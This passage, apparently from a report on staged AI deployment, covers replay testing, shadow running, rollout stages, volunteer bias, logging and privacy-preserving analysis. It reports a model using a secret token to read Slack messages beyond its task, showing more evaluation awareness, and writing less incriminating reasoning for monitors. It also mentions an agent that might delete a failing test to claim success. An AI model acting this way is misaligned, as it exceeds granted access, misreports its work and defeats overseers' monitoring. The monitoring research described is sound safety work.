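A developer can test its replay software before the next release by replaying the current model on its own past conversations and comparing the resulting failure rates with those already recorded. Any gap beyond sampling noise comes from the replay. Williams and colleagues also suggest taking prefixes from the most recent weeks, because failure rates drifted considerably while each model was in use.

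Suppose the company behind the hypothetical coding assistant, which fails when people resume a session after an idle hour, replays 200,000 user messages. About 1,000 of them come from users who resume idle sessions, if those users send messages as often as everyone else. But the fault occurs because the harness discards the model's earlier reasoning after the idle hour. A replay that sends the stored text straight to the model skips that step and misses the fault. To reproduce it, the company has to run the prefixes through the new harness, with the original times and the stored reasoning.

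### Agents with simulated tools

When the candidate is an agent, a second language model can simulate the responses to its tool calls. In OpenAI's Codex experiment, a judge compared pairs of simulated and real runs. It mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs, and in 49.5% when the simulating model had four kinds of help.

When the candidate made the same tool call as the old model, the simulator could reuse the answer from the original run, including a dropped connection or another temporary fault. This works less well once the candidate takes a different path. A copy of the code as it stood at the time let the simulator run many commands instead of predicting their output. The simulator could also look up past tool calls with their answers, and it had read-only access to network services. The researchers report that each of these resources improved realism by itself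 and that the gains added up.

An agent may misbehave more often in one of two runs even if a judge can't tell them apart. So the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks, and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real runs. When they ran GPT-5.5 on the same tasks before its release, it appeared more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff, in which Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote the final turn. A monitor rated the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and Sol received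 73. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

The gap of 34 to 73 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It is less certain that Astra would behave as well in real work. The simulated tools were a little easier to spot this time, and the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 42.6% of pairs. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol.

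That check catches only awareness that a model writes down. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning to judge misbehaviour. The system card reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Some of the drop in flags may therefore be due to less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

### Public conversations as a substitute

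Outsiders would find this difficult to repeat because only the developer has its private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method with the conversations described in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). Zhao's team offered free use of chatbots running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses.

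Williams and colleagues had three of OpenAI's newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but would often be wrong about whether a failure's rate will rise or fall.

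Outsiders also lack access to the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they look for misalignment. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for those failures from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so its real size is unclear.

WildChat's users were unusual as well as early. They needed no account, and 76% of the conversations used GPT-3.5. In a sample of the English conversations, Zhao and colleagues classed 62% as creative writing or general assistance and under 7% as coding. At least one of two automated filters marked 10.5% of user messages as toxic. Such messages are useful for studying forbidden content, but cleaning the data may remove them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of how conversations go wrong without anyone complaining, excludes explicit and adversarial conversations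 before drawing its sample. That suits a study of ordinary use, but a forecast from the same sample would underestimate the amount of forbidden content.

A newer edition of WildChat runs to July 2025, but it has huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, uses only the data from before September 2024 for this reason. All of WildChat's conversations were with OpenAI's models, so it may suit those models best. Nobody has shown that it can forecast the behaviour of other companies' models, or of agents.

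### Shadow running and a hospital's silent trial

Shadow running also keeps the new version's output away from users, but it uses current, live requests instead of stored ones. The new version can run on the real servers with the real settings, which removes much of the software error that made OpenAI's worst forecasts inaccurate. However, shadow running requires the developer to run both versions at once and wait for traffic to arrive. With replay, the developer can run a stored sample overnight and reuse it for every new candidate.

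Hospitals call shadow running a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model examines ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Many cases clear up without treatment, and the model estimates which infants will need surgery, so that fewer infants undergo invasive tests.

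Researchers trained a model to predict which kidneys would need surgery, using most of a set of 1,643 kidneys, and tested it on a random fifth they had held back. The model scored 0.90 on AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't, where guessing gives 0.50. From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new patients while doctors treated them as usual and never saw its estimates. On these 523 kidneys, the model scored 0.50 and, at its chosen threshold, marked every kidney as needing surgery.

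Kwong and colleagues first suspected that differences between the patients caused the model's low score. Those in the trial were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each infant's age and the side of the kidney raised its score only to 0.51. The researchers then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they converted the new images to JPEG, the model scored 0.85.

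They had found this remedy by experimenting on the trial's own data, so 0.85 could have been too high. They retrained the model with the new cases included and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where two variants scored 0.91 and 0.92. The model caught 97–99% of the kidneys that needed surgery but also flagged nearly half of those that didn't.

Replaying the hospital's stored images wouldn't have revealed the fault. The model did well on the held-back fifth, which consisted of stored images in the old file format. Only live inputs arrived as PNG files. A replay tests a model on inputs in their saved form, which may differ from the form the system will receive.

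Hiding the model's estimates from the doctors also kept those estimates from biasing the measurement. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child later had surgery. If the doctors had seen the estimates, a high one might have led them to operate, and the model would then have seemed right because they had followed it. A chat model's answers can rarely be checked against such a clear later outcome, so a developer who runs a chat model in shadow still depends on graders.

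### Reactions and consequences

In both methods, the user never sees the new output and so can't react to it. No one asks a follow-up question after a confusing answer or comes back the next day for more flattery. The old model also wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so the candidate never continues from its own. The missing reactions may partly explain why the forecast rate of encouraging emotional dependence was 10.6 per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 32.1. Williams and colleagues don't say how much of that gap comes from changes in what users wrote.

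Actions present a similar problem. A simulated tool can report that an agent has deleted a file, but it doesn't show what happens when a colleague later needs that file. Letting the new version act for real while it runs in shadow alongside the current one would be worse, since both might send the same email or pay the same bill. The developer can record what the new version tried to do and judge whether it should have, but can't observe the effects on other people and systems, or what the agent would have done next in response.

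Very rare failures are also hard to detect in a replay, though here more data would help. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting the rate for the uneven sample, but that works only if the developer can guess which conversations are risky.

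The Toronto team treats the silent trial as preparation for a clinical trial, in which doctors see the model's estimates. Until then, nobody can know whether the doctors would trust an estimate that contradicts their own judgement, or whether the infants would have fewer invasive tests.

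## Choosing the stages and the users in each

Once a new version can affect people, the developer must decide who will use it first. The first users should be able to cope with a failure, recognise it and report it quickly. Before a full release, the developer also needs a group that resembles the whole user base. Hardly any group meets both requirements, so a rollout often passes through several, usually in the order shown here.

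| Group | Finds well | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Crashes, features that don't switch on, obvious errors in daily work | Faults that depend on other people's tasks, devices or countries |
| Invited testers | Faults that take expert knowledge or a particular workplace to notice | Faults in any setting the developer didn't think of |
| Volunteers | Varied faults, often with precise written reports | Faults that affect occasional or inexperienced users |
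| Random canary | Faults nobody predicted, changes in average rates | Faults confined to very small groups |

Employees make good first users because engineers can ask them what happened and inspect their machines. But they belong to one organisation and do similar work, so Xia and colleagues expect outside volunteers to trigger bugs that employees don't. Employees may also run a different build from customers, as happened at Anthropic.

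A developer can invite testers to cover work that its own staff don't do, such as reviewing contracts or writing in Thai, but the product may come to suit only the people invited. *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues, 2018) describes a software company in the 1990s that tested a product at a single site and changed it in response to the results. The product then fitted that site so closely that the company couldn't sell it to other institutions.

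### Microsoft Office's rings

A larger stage makes a fault easier for the developer to notice, but it also lets the fault harm more people. A random 1% of the hypothetical coding assistant's users includes about 100 people who resume idle sessions, and a random 10% includes about 1,000. The larger stage gives the developer ten times as many chances to notice a fault in resumed sessions, but exposes ten times as many people to it. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is that the assistant forgets things, but an agent that can delete files should start with a smaller stage.

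Microsoft Office increases its stages roughly in this way. Xia and colleagues recommend the following sizes, durations and conditions for moving on.

| Ring | Users | Duration | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood (developers and staff who volunteer) | From under 100 to several hundred | Days to 1 week | People use the feature, and no serious fault worsens crashes or similar measures by more than about 10% |
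| Internal (staff who use the product regularly) | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | The same limit on serious faults, and no fall in use of the product |
| Insiders (outside volunteers) | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | Measures of the feature itself improve, and no other measure worsens |
| Production (ordinary users) | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The feature proves effective, sometimes after weighing gains against losses |

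To evaluate the scheme, Xia and colleagues examined the logs of Office rollouts over several months in 2018, with hundreds of rollouts in each ring. Microsoft's software compared users of the new version with the ring's control group after three days, seven days and, in longer rollouts, up to 28 days. The researchers counted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.01. They distinguished "guardrail" measures, such as crashes and loading times, which a release should never worsen, from measures of how much the new feature helps users.

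In the two staff rings, 35% of rollouts showed a significant change in a guardrail measure. The change appeared within three days in 79% of these rollouts and by the seventh day in the rest. Most changes were between 10% and 50%. Extending these stages to two weeks would have added only about 20% more users, and the researchers estimate that it would have revealed a new change in 3% of rollouts.

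About 30% of rollouts to volunteers and ordinary users showed a significant change in a guardrail measure, and 61% showed one in a measure of the feature's success or use. Most of these changes were smaller than 10%, so the later rings revealed changes that the smaller staff rings could hardly have detected.

These percentages don't show how many faults the rings caught, because the researchers didn't separate improvements from harm and some of the changes must have been due to chance. If a rollout tracked 20 unrelated measures, for example, a harmless release would have about an 18% chance of showing at least one difference with a p-value below 0.01. The researchers' claim that control groups speed up detection rests on their own experience, since they didn't run rollouts without control groups for comparison.

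### Who volunteers

Volunteers who resemble ordinary users in one respect can differ greatly in another. ESET, a maker of security software, lets anyone download its test versions. Stavova and colleagues compared about 77,000 volunteers' installations with about 499,000 ordinary ones. The hardware was very similar, and only 52 of the ordinary installations had a combination of processor type, memory and Windows version that no volunteer had.

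ESET's volunteers would have seemed representative if it had checked only their hardware, but their countries differed much more from those of ordinary users. Iran accounted for 16.2% of ordinary installations but 3.0% of the volunteers', and the United States for 10.1% and 2.0%. Mexico supplied the most volunteers, at 7.4%. Volunteers were also almost three years younger on average, rated their computer skills slightly higher and were more often IT technicians, though only about 5% of users answered these questions.

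Firefox 4 beta testers seem to have been an even narrower group. According to Mozilla's *Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users?* (2010), 96% of the testers who answered a survey were male, over 75% were under 35, and 71% called their technical skills advanced. Only about 7% of testers answered, so the survey may overrepresent the most enthusiastic testers.

Such differences matter for finding faults only if they affect how the product behaves. Mozilla's *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) reports that fewer than 3% of people using pre-release versions agreed to send detailed performance data when asked. Mozilla could check for bias because nearly every copy of Firefox reported its start-up time anyway. It found no significant difference between those start-up times and the ones from people who had opted in, but it had no such check for the couple of hundred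 other measures it collected.

Li, Kivett and colleagues (2011), in *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software*, found differences between Windows testers and later users that did affect quality. They studied crashes and freezes among millions of users and examined 18 characteristics of how people used Windows. The five with the most influence on quality were the number of applications a person ran, whether the manufacturer had pre-installed Windows, whether Windows was the 64-bit edition, and membership in each of two language or regional groups. All five differed between testers and later users. Adjusting for the differences made Microsoft's predictions of quality after release about 59% more accurate.

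A developer can use the same approach to choose users for an AI system. The developer should balance the attributes that affect failures before those that are just easy to ask about, such as age and sex. For a coding assistant, the relevant attributes might include the operating system, the size of the codebase, the language of the request and the length of breaks between messages. Past failures are a good source for this list, although a new version can fail in a way that depends on something else.

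### Quotas and weights

Opt-in bias arises when volunteers differ from other users in a way that affects the result. Suppose the company gives its new coding assistant to 20,000 volunteers. They are enthusiasts who rarely leave a session idle, so the fault affects only 0.05% of them, compared with 0.5% of all users. The stage then includes 10 affected people instead of 100 and produces about 2 extra complaints a week instead of 20. A group this size makes about 400 complaints in a normal week, so nobody is likely to notice 2 more.

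With a quota, the company reserves places for a group it wants to observe. It might fill 1,000 of the 20,000 places with randomly chosen users who have recently resumed an idle session.

| Stage of 20,000 users | People who resume idle sessions | Extra complaints per week |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10 | 2 |
| Random canary | 100 | 20 |
| Stage with a quota of 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

The quota makes the fault obvious, but only because the company already knew that idle sessions might matter. It also makes the fault look ten times as common as it is, since 5% of users in the stage resume idle sessions instead of 0.5%. The company can correct the overall rate by giving each of these users less weight.

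Reweighting can also correct a group that contains too few of some kind of user. Each person's weight is

weight = share of that kind of user among all users ÷ share in the stage

For volunteers who resume idle sessions, the weight is 0.5% ÷ 0.05% = 10. Weighting raises the volunteers' expected complaint rate under the new version from 2.01% to 2.10%, the same as for a random group.

Weighting corrects the average, but the weighted figure still depends on ten affected users instead of the 100 they represent. Each additional complaint from one of the ten counts as ten complaints. Even with the fault, each user has only a 22% chance of complaining in a given week, so there is about an 8% chance that none of the ten complains that week.

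If no volunteer resumes an idle session, the company cannot reweight its results, because the formula would divide by zero. It could leave users who resume idle sessions out of the calculation, but then its estimate would cover only everyone else. It could also assume that these users encounter failures as often as others do, but in this case that assumption is wrong. The only real remedy is to recruit some users who resume idle sessions.

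### When adjustment fails

Weighting also works only if volunteers behave like the users they represent. A volunteer who resumes an idle session might notice that the assistant has lost earlier context and start a new session, while a less experienced user keeps struggling with the old one. Both would count as the same kind of user, but the volunteer would have less reason to complain.

Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, used a Windows feature release to measure this problem. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on the feature for a random group of devices. During the same two weeks, some other users had the feature because they had turned it on themselves. The researchers used the random group to find the feature's true effect, then tested whether statistical adjustment could recover it from the volunteers' data. They adjusted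 for device specifications and usage, since the volunteers used their devices more often and more intensively than others.

Careful adjustment removed the bias for a general measure of performance, but not for the measure that the feature was designed to change. The best adjusted estimate was a 54% fall in the probability of the outcome, when the true fall was 43%, and an unadjusted comparison was almost as accurate. The researchers suspect that the volunteers differed in some way that Microsoft hadn't recorded. The recorded characteristics were almost useless for predicting that outcome among the volunteers.

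Even for the successful estimate, the researchers first removed 32% of the devices in the volunteers' dataset. Nearly all of these belonged to owners who had been very unlikely to turn the feature on, and too few volunteers resembled those owners for a reliable comparison. With those devices included, most of the methods overestimated the effect somewhat.

A standard check for missing information was misleading here. It measures how strong an unrecorded difference between users would have to be to reduce the estimated effect to zero. The biased estimate passed easily because the estimated effect was large, while the accurate estimate looked fragile because the effect was tiny. A developer without the random group would have had good reason to trust the biased estimate. The volunteers' data still gave the right direction for both effects and correctly ranked groups of devices by how strongly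 the feature affected them.

The timing of an upgrade can cause the same bias. *Causal Inference in Repeated Observational Studies* (2015) followed 10.5 million eBay users for a year as they chose whether and when to move to new versions of a product. Simple estimates of the new versions' effects were "hugely misleading".

A developer can avoid part of the problem by keeping a random subset of the volunteers on the old version as a control group, as Microsoft Office does. The comparison still measures only volunteers, and it can't reveal a fault that none of them can trigger.

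### Keeping a canary random

A random canary avoids opt-in bias only if the people chosen receive the new version, which can take days on phones. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Compliance bias in mobile experiments* (2018) explains that mobile experiments can violate the usual assumption that everyone in the test group gets the new version immediately. Someone who uses an app every day on a fast connection may update long before someone who opens it once a month.

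If the developer compares only the people who have updated with the whole control group, it is again comparing keen users with ordinary ones. It is fairer to compare everyone assigned to the new version with everyone assigned to the old one. A fault will look smaller at first, because some people in the first group haven't received the update yet, but the two groups remain alike. The developer can also send the control group an update that changes nothing, then compare the people in each group who have installed their update.

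The developer should also check that the groups have the planned sizes. Xia and colleagues treat an unexpected ratio between group sizes as a reason to discard the results. Suppose a company splits users evenly between two versions but receives records from 20,000 people on the old version and 19,000 on the new one. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. The new version may be crashing for some users before it can send telemetry, in which case its records come only from users for whom it works.

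Versions should normally be assigned by user rather than by request. If the company chose a version of the coding assistant at random for each message, a session could begin on the old version and continue on the new one. The company then couldn't tell which version had caused a complaint, and some people in the control group would also encounter the fault.

Random selection represents each group only in proportion to its size. If 200 of the assistant's two million users write in a particular language, a 1% canary will contain two of them on average. The developer needs to supplement the random canary with quotas for small groups that could suffer serious harm.

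### A car waking from sleep

In October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system, to cars in a limited early-access programme. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes a fault that appeared only when a car woke from "Sentry Mode" or "Summon Standby Mode". The software could then break the communication between two of the car's chips, one of which sleeps in these modes to save power.

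After such a wake-up, the neural networks that process video could run less consistently and misjudge the speed of other vehicles. The car could then give false collision warnings, or brake suddenly for no reason and be hit from behind. Like the fault in the hypothetical coding assistant, this one could escape any test that started with the system already awake.

Tesla released the software late on Saturday 23 October, and customers began reporting false warnings and braking the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. By Sunday evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault and had written a fix, which they tested overnight and began sending out on Monday morning. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to issue a formal recall.

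The recall covered 11,728 cars. By 27 October Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and it knew of no crashes or injuries. When Tesla first filed the recall report, on 29 October, all but 17 of the cars had the corrected software or a later version.

Remote software updates are often attractive because they allow a quick response like this one, but the chronology in the recall report begins with customers' reports and mentions no automatic alarm from telemetry. Sudden braking is easy for a driver to notice and frightening enough to report. A subtler fault with the same trigger might have gone unreported for much longer.

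A smaller first stage would have put fewer people at risk but might have revealed nothing. The 39 reports amount to about one for every 300 cars. If Tesla had started with 1% of these cars, about 117, it would have had roughly a 68% chance of receiving no reports over the same period, assuming that drivers reported independently and at the same rate. To use such a small stage safely, Tesla would have needed a more sensitive signal than complaints, such as a comparison of emergency braking per mile under the new and old software.

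Tesla stopped the false alarms by switching off automatic emergency braking, but this also removed a protection that drivers might have needed that day. Before the first stage, a developer should work out which functions it can safely switch off and whether it can restore the old version instead.

### Groups chosen to limit misuse

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted the first release of a new model (Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, respectively). Restrictions meant to limit misuse also determine which faults the developer can see.

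Vetted organisations can be excellent at finding some kinds of failure. A security company may recognise that a model's attack plan would work, or that an agent has exceeded its permissions, when an ordinary user would not. Such organisations can also keep detailed records and speak directly to the developer's engineers, and the developer knows whom to contact if the model does something dangerous.

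A vetted group, however, has the same weaknesses as an invited group when used as a sample of future users. Its members probably do similar work and have more technical skill than most. They may never ask for medical advice, use an old phone or return to a conversation after a lonely week. Weighting the results can't correct for this if the group includes no one who does these things.

The number of people with access can also be misleading, because the staff of one organisation may all use the same tools and settings. If a developer admits 50 organisations with 400 users each, 20,000 people have access, as many as in the coding assistant's canary. But if a fault depends on those settings, the developer has tested something closer to 50 environments than 20,000.

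Vetted users may also receive a different product. A developer might relax the safeguards for security researchers and tighten them for the public. The developer then can't use the restricted stage to measure how often the public safeguards refuse harmless requests, or how easily people get around them. If the general release adds a new app, memory or tools, the developer won't have tested those with the vetted group either.

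A developer can make a restricted release more useful for finding faults by admitting organisations that do different kinds of work and keeping some of their users on the previous model as a control group. It can also have employees and vetted testers use the public version, with its full safeguards, before release. But when the developer opens access to the public, it should start again with a small, randomly chosen group of users (a canary), even if the vetted organisations have used the model for a long time without trouble.

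## What to record, and what privacy rules leave out

A staged deployment can catch a fault only if the fault leaves some trace in the developer's records. If the company behind the hypothetical coding assistant recorded only crashes and complaints, it would see about 420 complaints a week from its canary instead of 400, with no sign of what the extra 20 had in common. The company needs to know what the model, the software and the user were doing when an answer went wrong. Much of that information is private, so the company also has to decide how much to collect, and from whom.

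### What a useful record contains

Suppose someone using the new version leaves a session idle for 74 minutes and then resumes it. The harness should clear the model's old reasoning once, but it does so on every turn. Here is an invented record of the ninth turn after the break.

| Field | Invented value | What it helps the developer find |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, harness and instructions | Model 12, harness 408, instructions 77 | The change that introduced a fault |
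| Group | Canary | Differences from the control group |
| Client and device | Command-line tool 3.1, Linux laptop | Faults in one app or operating system |
| Server type | Chip type B, 8-bit precision | Faults in how the company runs the model |
| Session length | 52 turns | Faults that build up over a session |
| Idle time before the session resumed | 74 minutes | Faults that follow a break |
| Times the harness has cleared old reasoning since then | 9 | Lost context |
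| Tool calls in this turn | 6 calls, no errors, 4 repeats of earlier calls | Failed tools, loops and repeated work |
| User's behaviour | Rephrased the request twice, then left | Trouble that nobody reports |
| Complaint or rating | None | Trouble that somebody reports |
| Grader label | Repeats finished work (grader version 5) | Bad answers that cause no error |

The number of times the harness has cleared the reasoning exposes the fault, because it should never exceed one. An engineer who writes a function that deletes something can easily count how often it runs. Without that count, the company could still use the idle time to see that repeated work was more common after long breaks. The error count and the complaint field show nothing wrong.

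The company needs the same record for turns that go well, or it can't calculate a failure rate. If it can't store everything, it can keep every flagged turn and a random 1% of the rest, as long as it marks the sampled turns and counts each as 100. Records must also stay usable months later. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and security methods for agents, recommends versioned records that engineers can use to reproduce and audit a run, with personal data removed where necessary.

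### What each signal misses

Every signal of failure can stay silent when something is wrong and go off when nothing is.

| Signal | Why it can miss a failure | Why it can be a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Most users don't write, and some never notice the failure | People also complain about prices and changes they dislike |
| Approval ratings | Users may enjoy the fault | A correct answer can be unwelcome |
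| Retries and edits | The user accepts a wrong answer or gives up | The user is refining their own request |
| Abandoned sessions | The user stays and struggles | The user got what they needed |
| Errors and crashes | A wrong answer causes no error, and a crashed client may send nothing | Agents often try a command that fails, then recover |
| Grader labels | The grader overlooks the failure | The grader flags a harmless answer |

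In the hypothetical case, only about 22% of affected users complain in a given week, and they aren't a random sample. People who rely on the assistant for work may complain at once, while first-time users may just leave. User approval can even reward a fault, as it did with OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update.

Retries and edits come from far more users than complaints do, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a study of about 250,000 conversations, designed by a Stanford team. It found that friction between people and Claude was common but often productive, because seeing a first attempt helped people clarify what they wanted. A developer should therefore compare retries in the canary and control groups rather than treat each retry as a failure.

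To detect clients that crash before they can report, the developer can have the server log the start of each session and count the sessions with no recorded end. The client can also save a crash report on the device and send it when it restarts, but this won't help if the client never restarts.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

Graders can check far more answers than people can, but when a failure is rare, even a small false-positive rate produces more false alarms than real detections. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, as a grader on 161 labelled prompts. It caught 54.8% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the healthy cases. Suppose the company uses a grader with the same error rates to check one session from each user in the canary and control groups, and every resumed session in the canary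 shows the fault.

| | Canary | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions checked | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Sessions with the fault | 100 | 0 |
| Correct flags | 55 | 0 |
| False flags | 1,035 | 1,040 |
| All flags | 1,090 | 1,040 |

About 95% of the canary's flags are false. The canary has 50 more flags than the control group, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about 45, so the company would probably dismiss the excess. If the company looks only at the 100 resumed sessions in each group, it finds about 55 flags in the canary and 5 in the control group. It can make that comparison only if it has recorded idle time.

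A developer can also correct for the grader's errors:

estimated failure rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the canary, this gives (5.45% − 5.2%) ÷ (54.8% − 5.2%), or about 0.5%, which is right. But the correction requires a very accurate false-positive rate. If the true rate were 5.7%, the same calculation would give a negative failure rate, and a test on 161 prompts can't distinguish 5.2% from 5.7%. Checking more sessions wouldn't reduce the error in the false-positive rate.

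False positives also depend on what people ask. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compared flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with scores from a separate model. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests for job-application advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The job-application requests were perhaps flagged because CVs contain so much personal information. If more people apply for jobs in January, the flag rate may rise even though the model hasn't changed. A control group helps because its members also apply for jobs, so its flag rate should rise too.

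To measure the rarest failures, a grader must make almost no mistakes. OpenAI's grader flagged unsafe replies about self-harm from GPT-5.4 at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 27,000 would produce that figure even if the model never failed. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies contains about 26 flagged replies, which people could read if privacy rules allow it. Reading random unflagged replies to learn how many failures the grader misses would take far too long, but the developer can test the grader on known failures instead. Williams and colleagues had each grader label only the final reply in a conversation, so their rates don't count failures in earlier replies.

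### Recording an agent's whole run

An agent's final answer is often the least informative part of the record. An agent that reports that all tests now pass may have fixed the code or deleted the failing test, and only its actions show which. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) therefore recommends recording, for every step, the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it actually took, and what the tool or service returned. In the paper's example, an agent misreads an instruction in its first step and ends up in an endless loop much later. An engineer who sees only the loop would look for the cause in the wrong place.

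A long run can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and most of them are irrelevant to any one failure, so engineers need a consistent structure to search it. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software records, defines common names for model calls and other agent activity so engineers can analyse runs from different harnesses together.

Dubey tested how much an inexpensive monitor can learn from such records, using 2,823 agent runs, many with deliberately introduced faults. The monitor learns from healthy runs what the next step usually looks like, including the agent's words, its choice of tool, the delay and any errors. It then adds up the surprises:

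S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) measures how unusual step t is compared with healthy runs, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. One odd step has little effect on S, but a series of slightly odd steps adds up. Each step takes less than a millisecond to process, so a developer can check every run.

These experiments also suggest that tool results are worth recording. When the monitor could compare them with the agent's queries and with one another, it detected 59% of the faults that corrupted the content an agent received, up from 28%. Removing the probabilities that the model assigned to its words made no measurable difference, so they weren't worth storing in these tests.

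The monitor has a serious weakness for staged deployment, because what counts as a normal step may differ in a new model. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and applied it to another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and was barely better than chance at distinguishing failures from healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model fixed most of this. But recalibration requires healthy runs of the new version, and the developer may not yet know which runs are healthy.

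Simple rules avoid this problem. One of Dubey's checks recalculates a total from the tool results and compares it with the total the agent reported, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures in the first set of runs and 93% in a second set. They raised no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2%. The rules only work on tasks with a total to recalculate or a known list of calls, which most requests to a general assistant don't have.

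Most of the faults in these experiments were artificial. On a small set of natural failures, the monitor did no better than chance without recalibration, but a check for runs that ended without an answer caught all seven. A developer should probably start with checks like this and use a statistical monitor only as a supplement.

### Studying conversations without reading them

A full record of an agent's run can contain source code, private files and passwords, and a chat can contain a medical history. Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio so that Anthropic could look for patterns in conversations without people reading them. Clio first has a model answer questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with. It turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into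 k groups by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average of its members. Finally, another model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and short description for the group.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The first model and the model that describes the groups both have instructions to leave out private details. Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any description that still contains private information. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that employees get no access to raw conversations through this kind of analysis.

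In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio can find patterns without anyone listing them in advance. Anthropic used it in this way after releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, and adjusted its safety measures in response.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for identifying rare behaviour, and the hypothetical fault shows why. If Clio groups conversations by task, the 100 affected users in the canary are scattered among people building websites and people fixing databases. If it groups conversations by what the user objected to, the affected users would be in the same group, but perhaps only 22 of them mention the problem in a given week. With a minimum of 50 accounts per group, Clio would discard it.

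Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that a question asking what went wrong in each conversation will produce a problem even where there was none. The developer should always allow "nothing notable" as an answer. The outside researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can compare the categories with the original conversations.

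For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link results to accounts. This lets investigators find smaller patterns but gives users less privacy than the ordinary process.

Clio's ordinary protections have no mathematical guarantee, and researchers disagree about how well they work. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that held synthetic medical chats among real conversations from WildChat. They extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic chats. Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, considers such an attack impractical against the real service. It hired specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply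 that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Despite the audit's result, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which will make rare failures even harder to see.

### Adding noise on purpose

Differential privacy does offer a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result:

probability with the data ≤ e^ε × probability without the data

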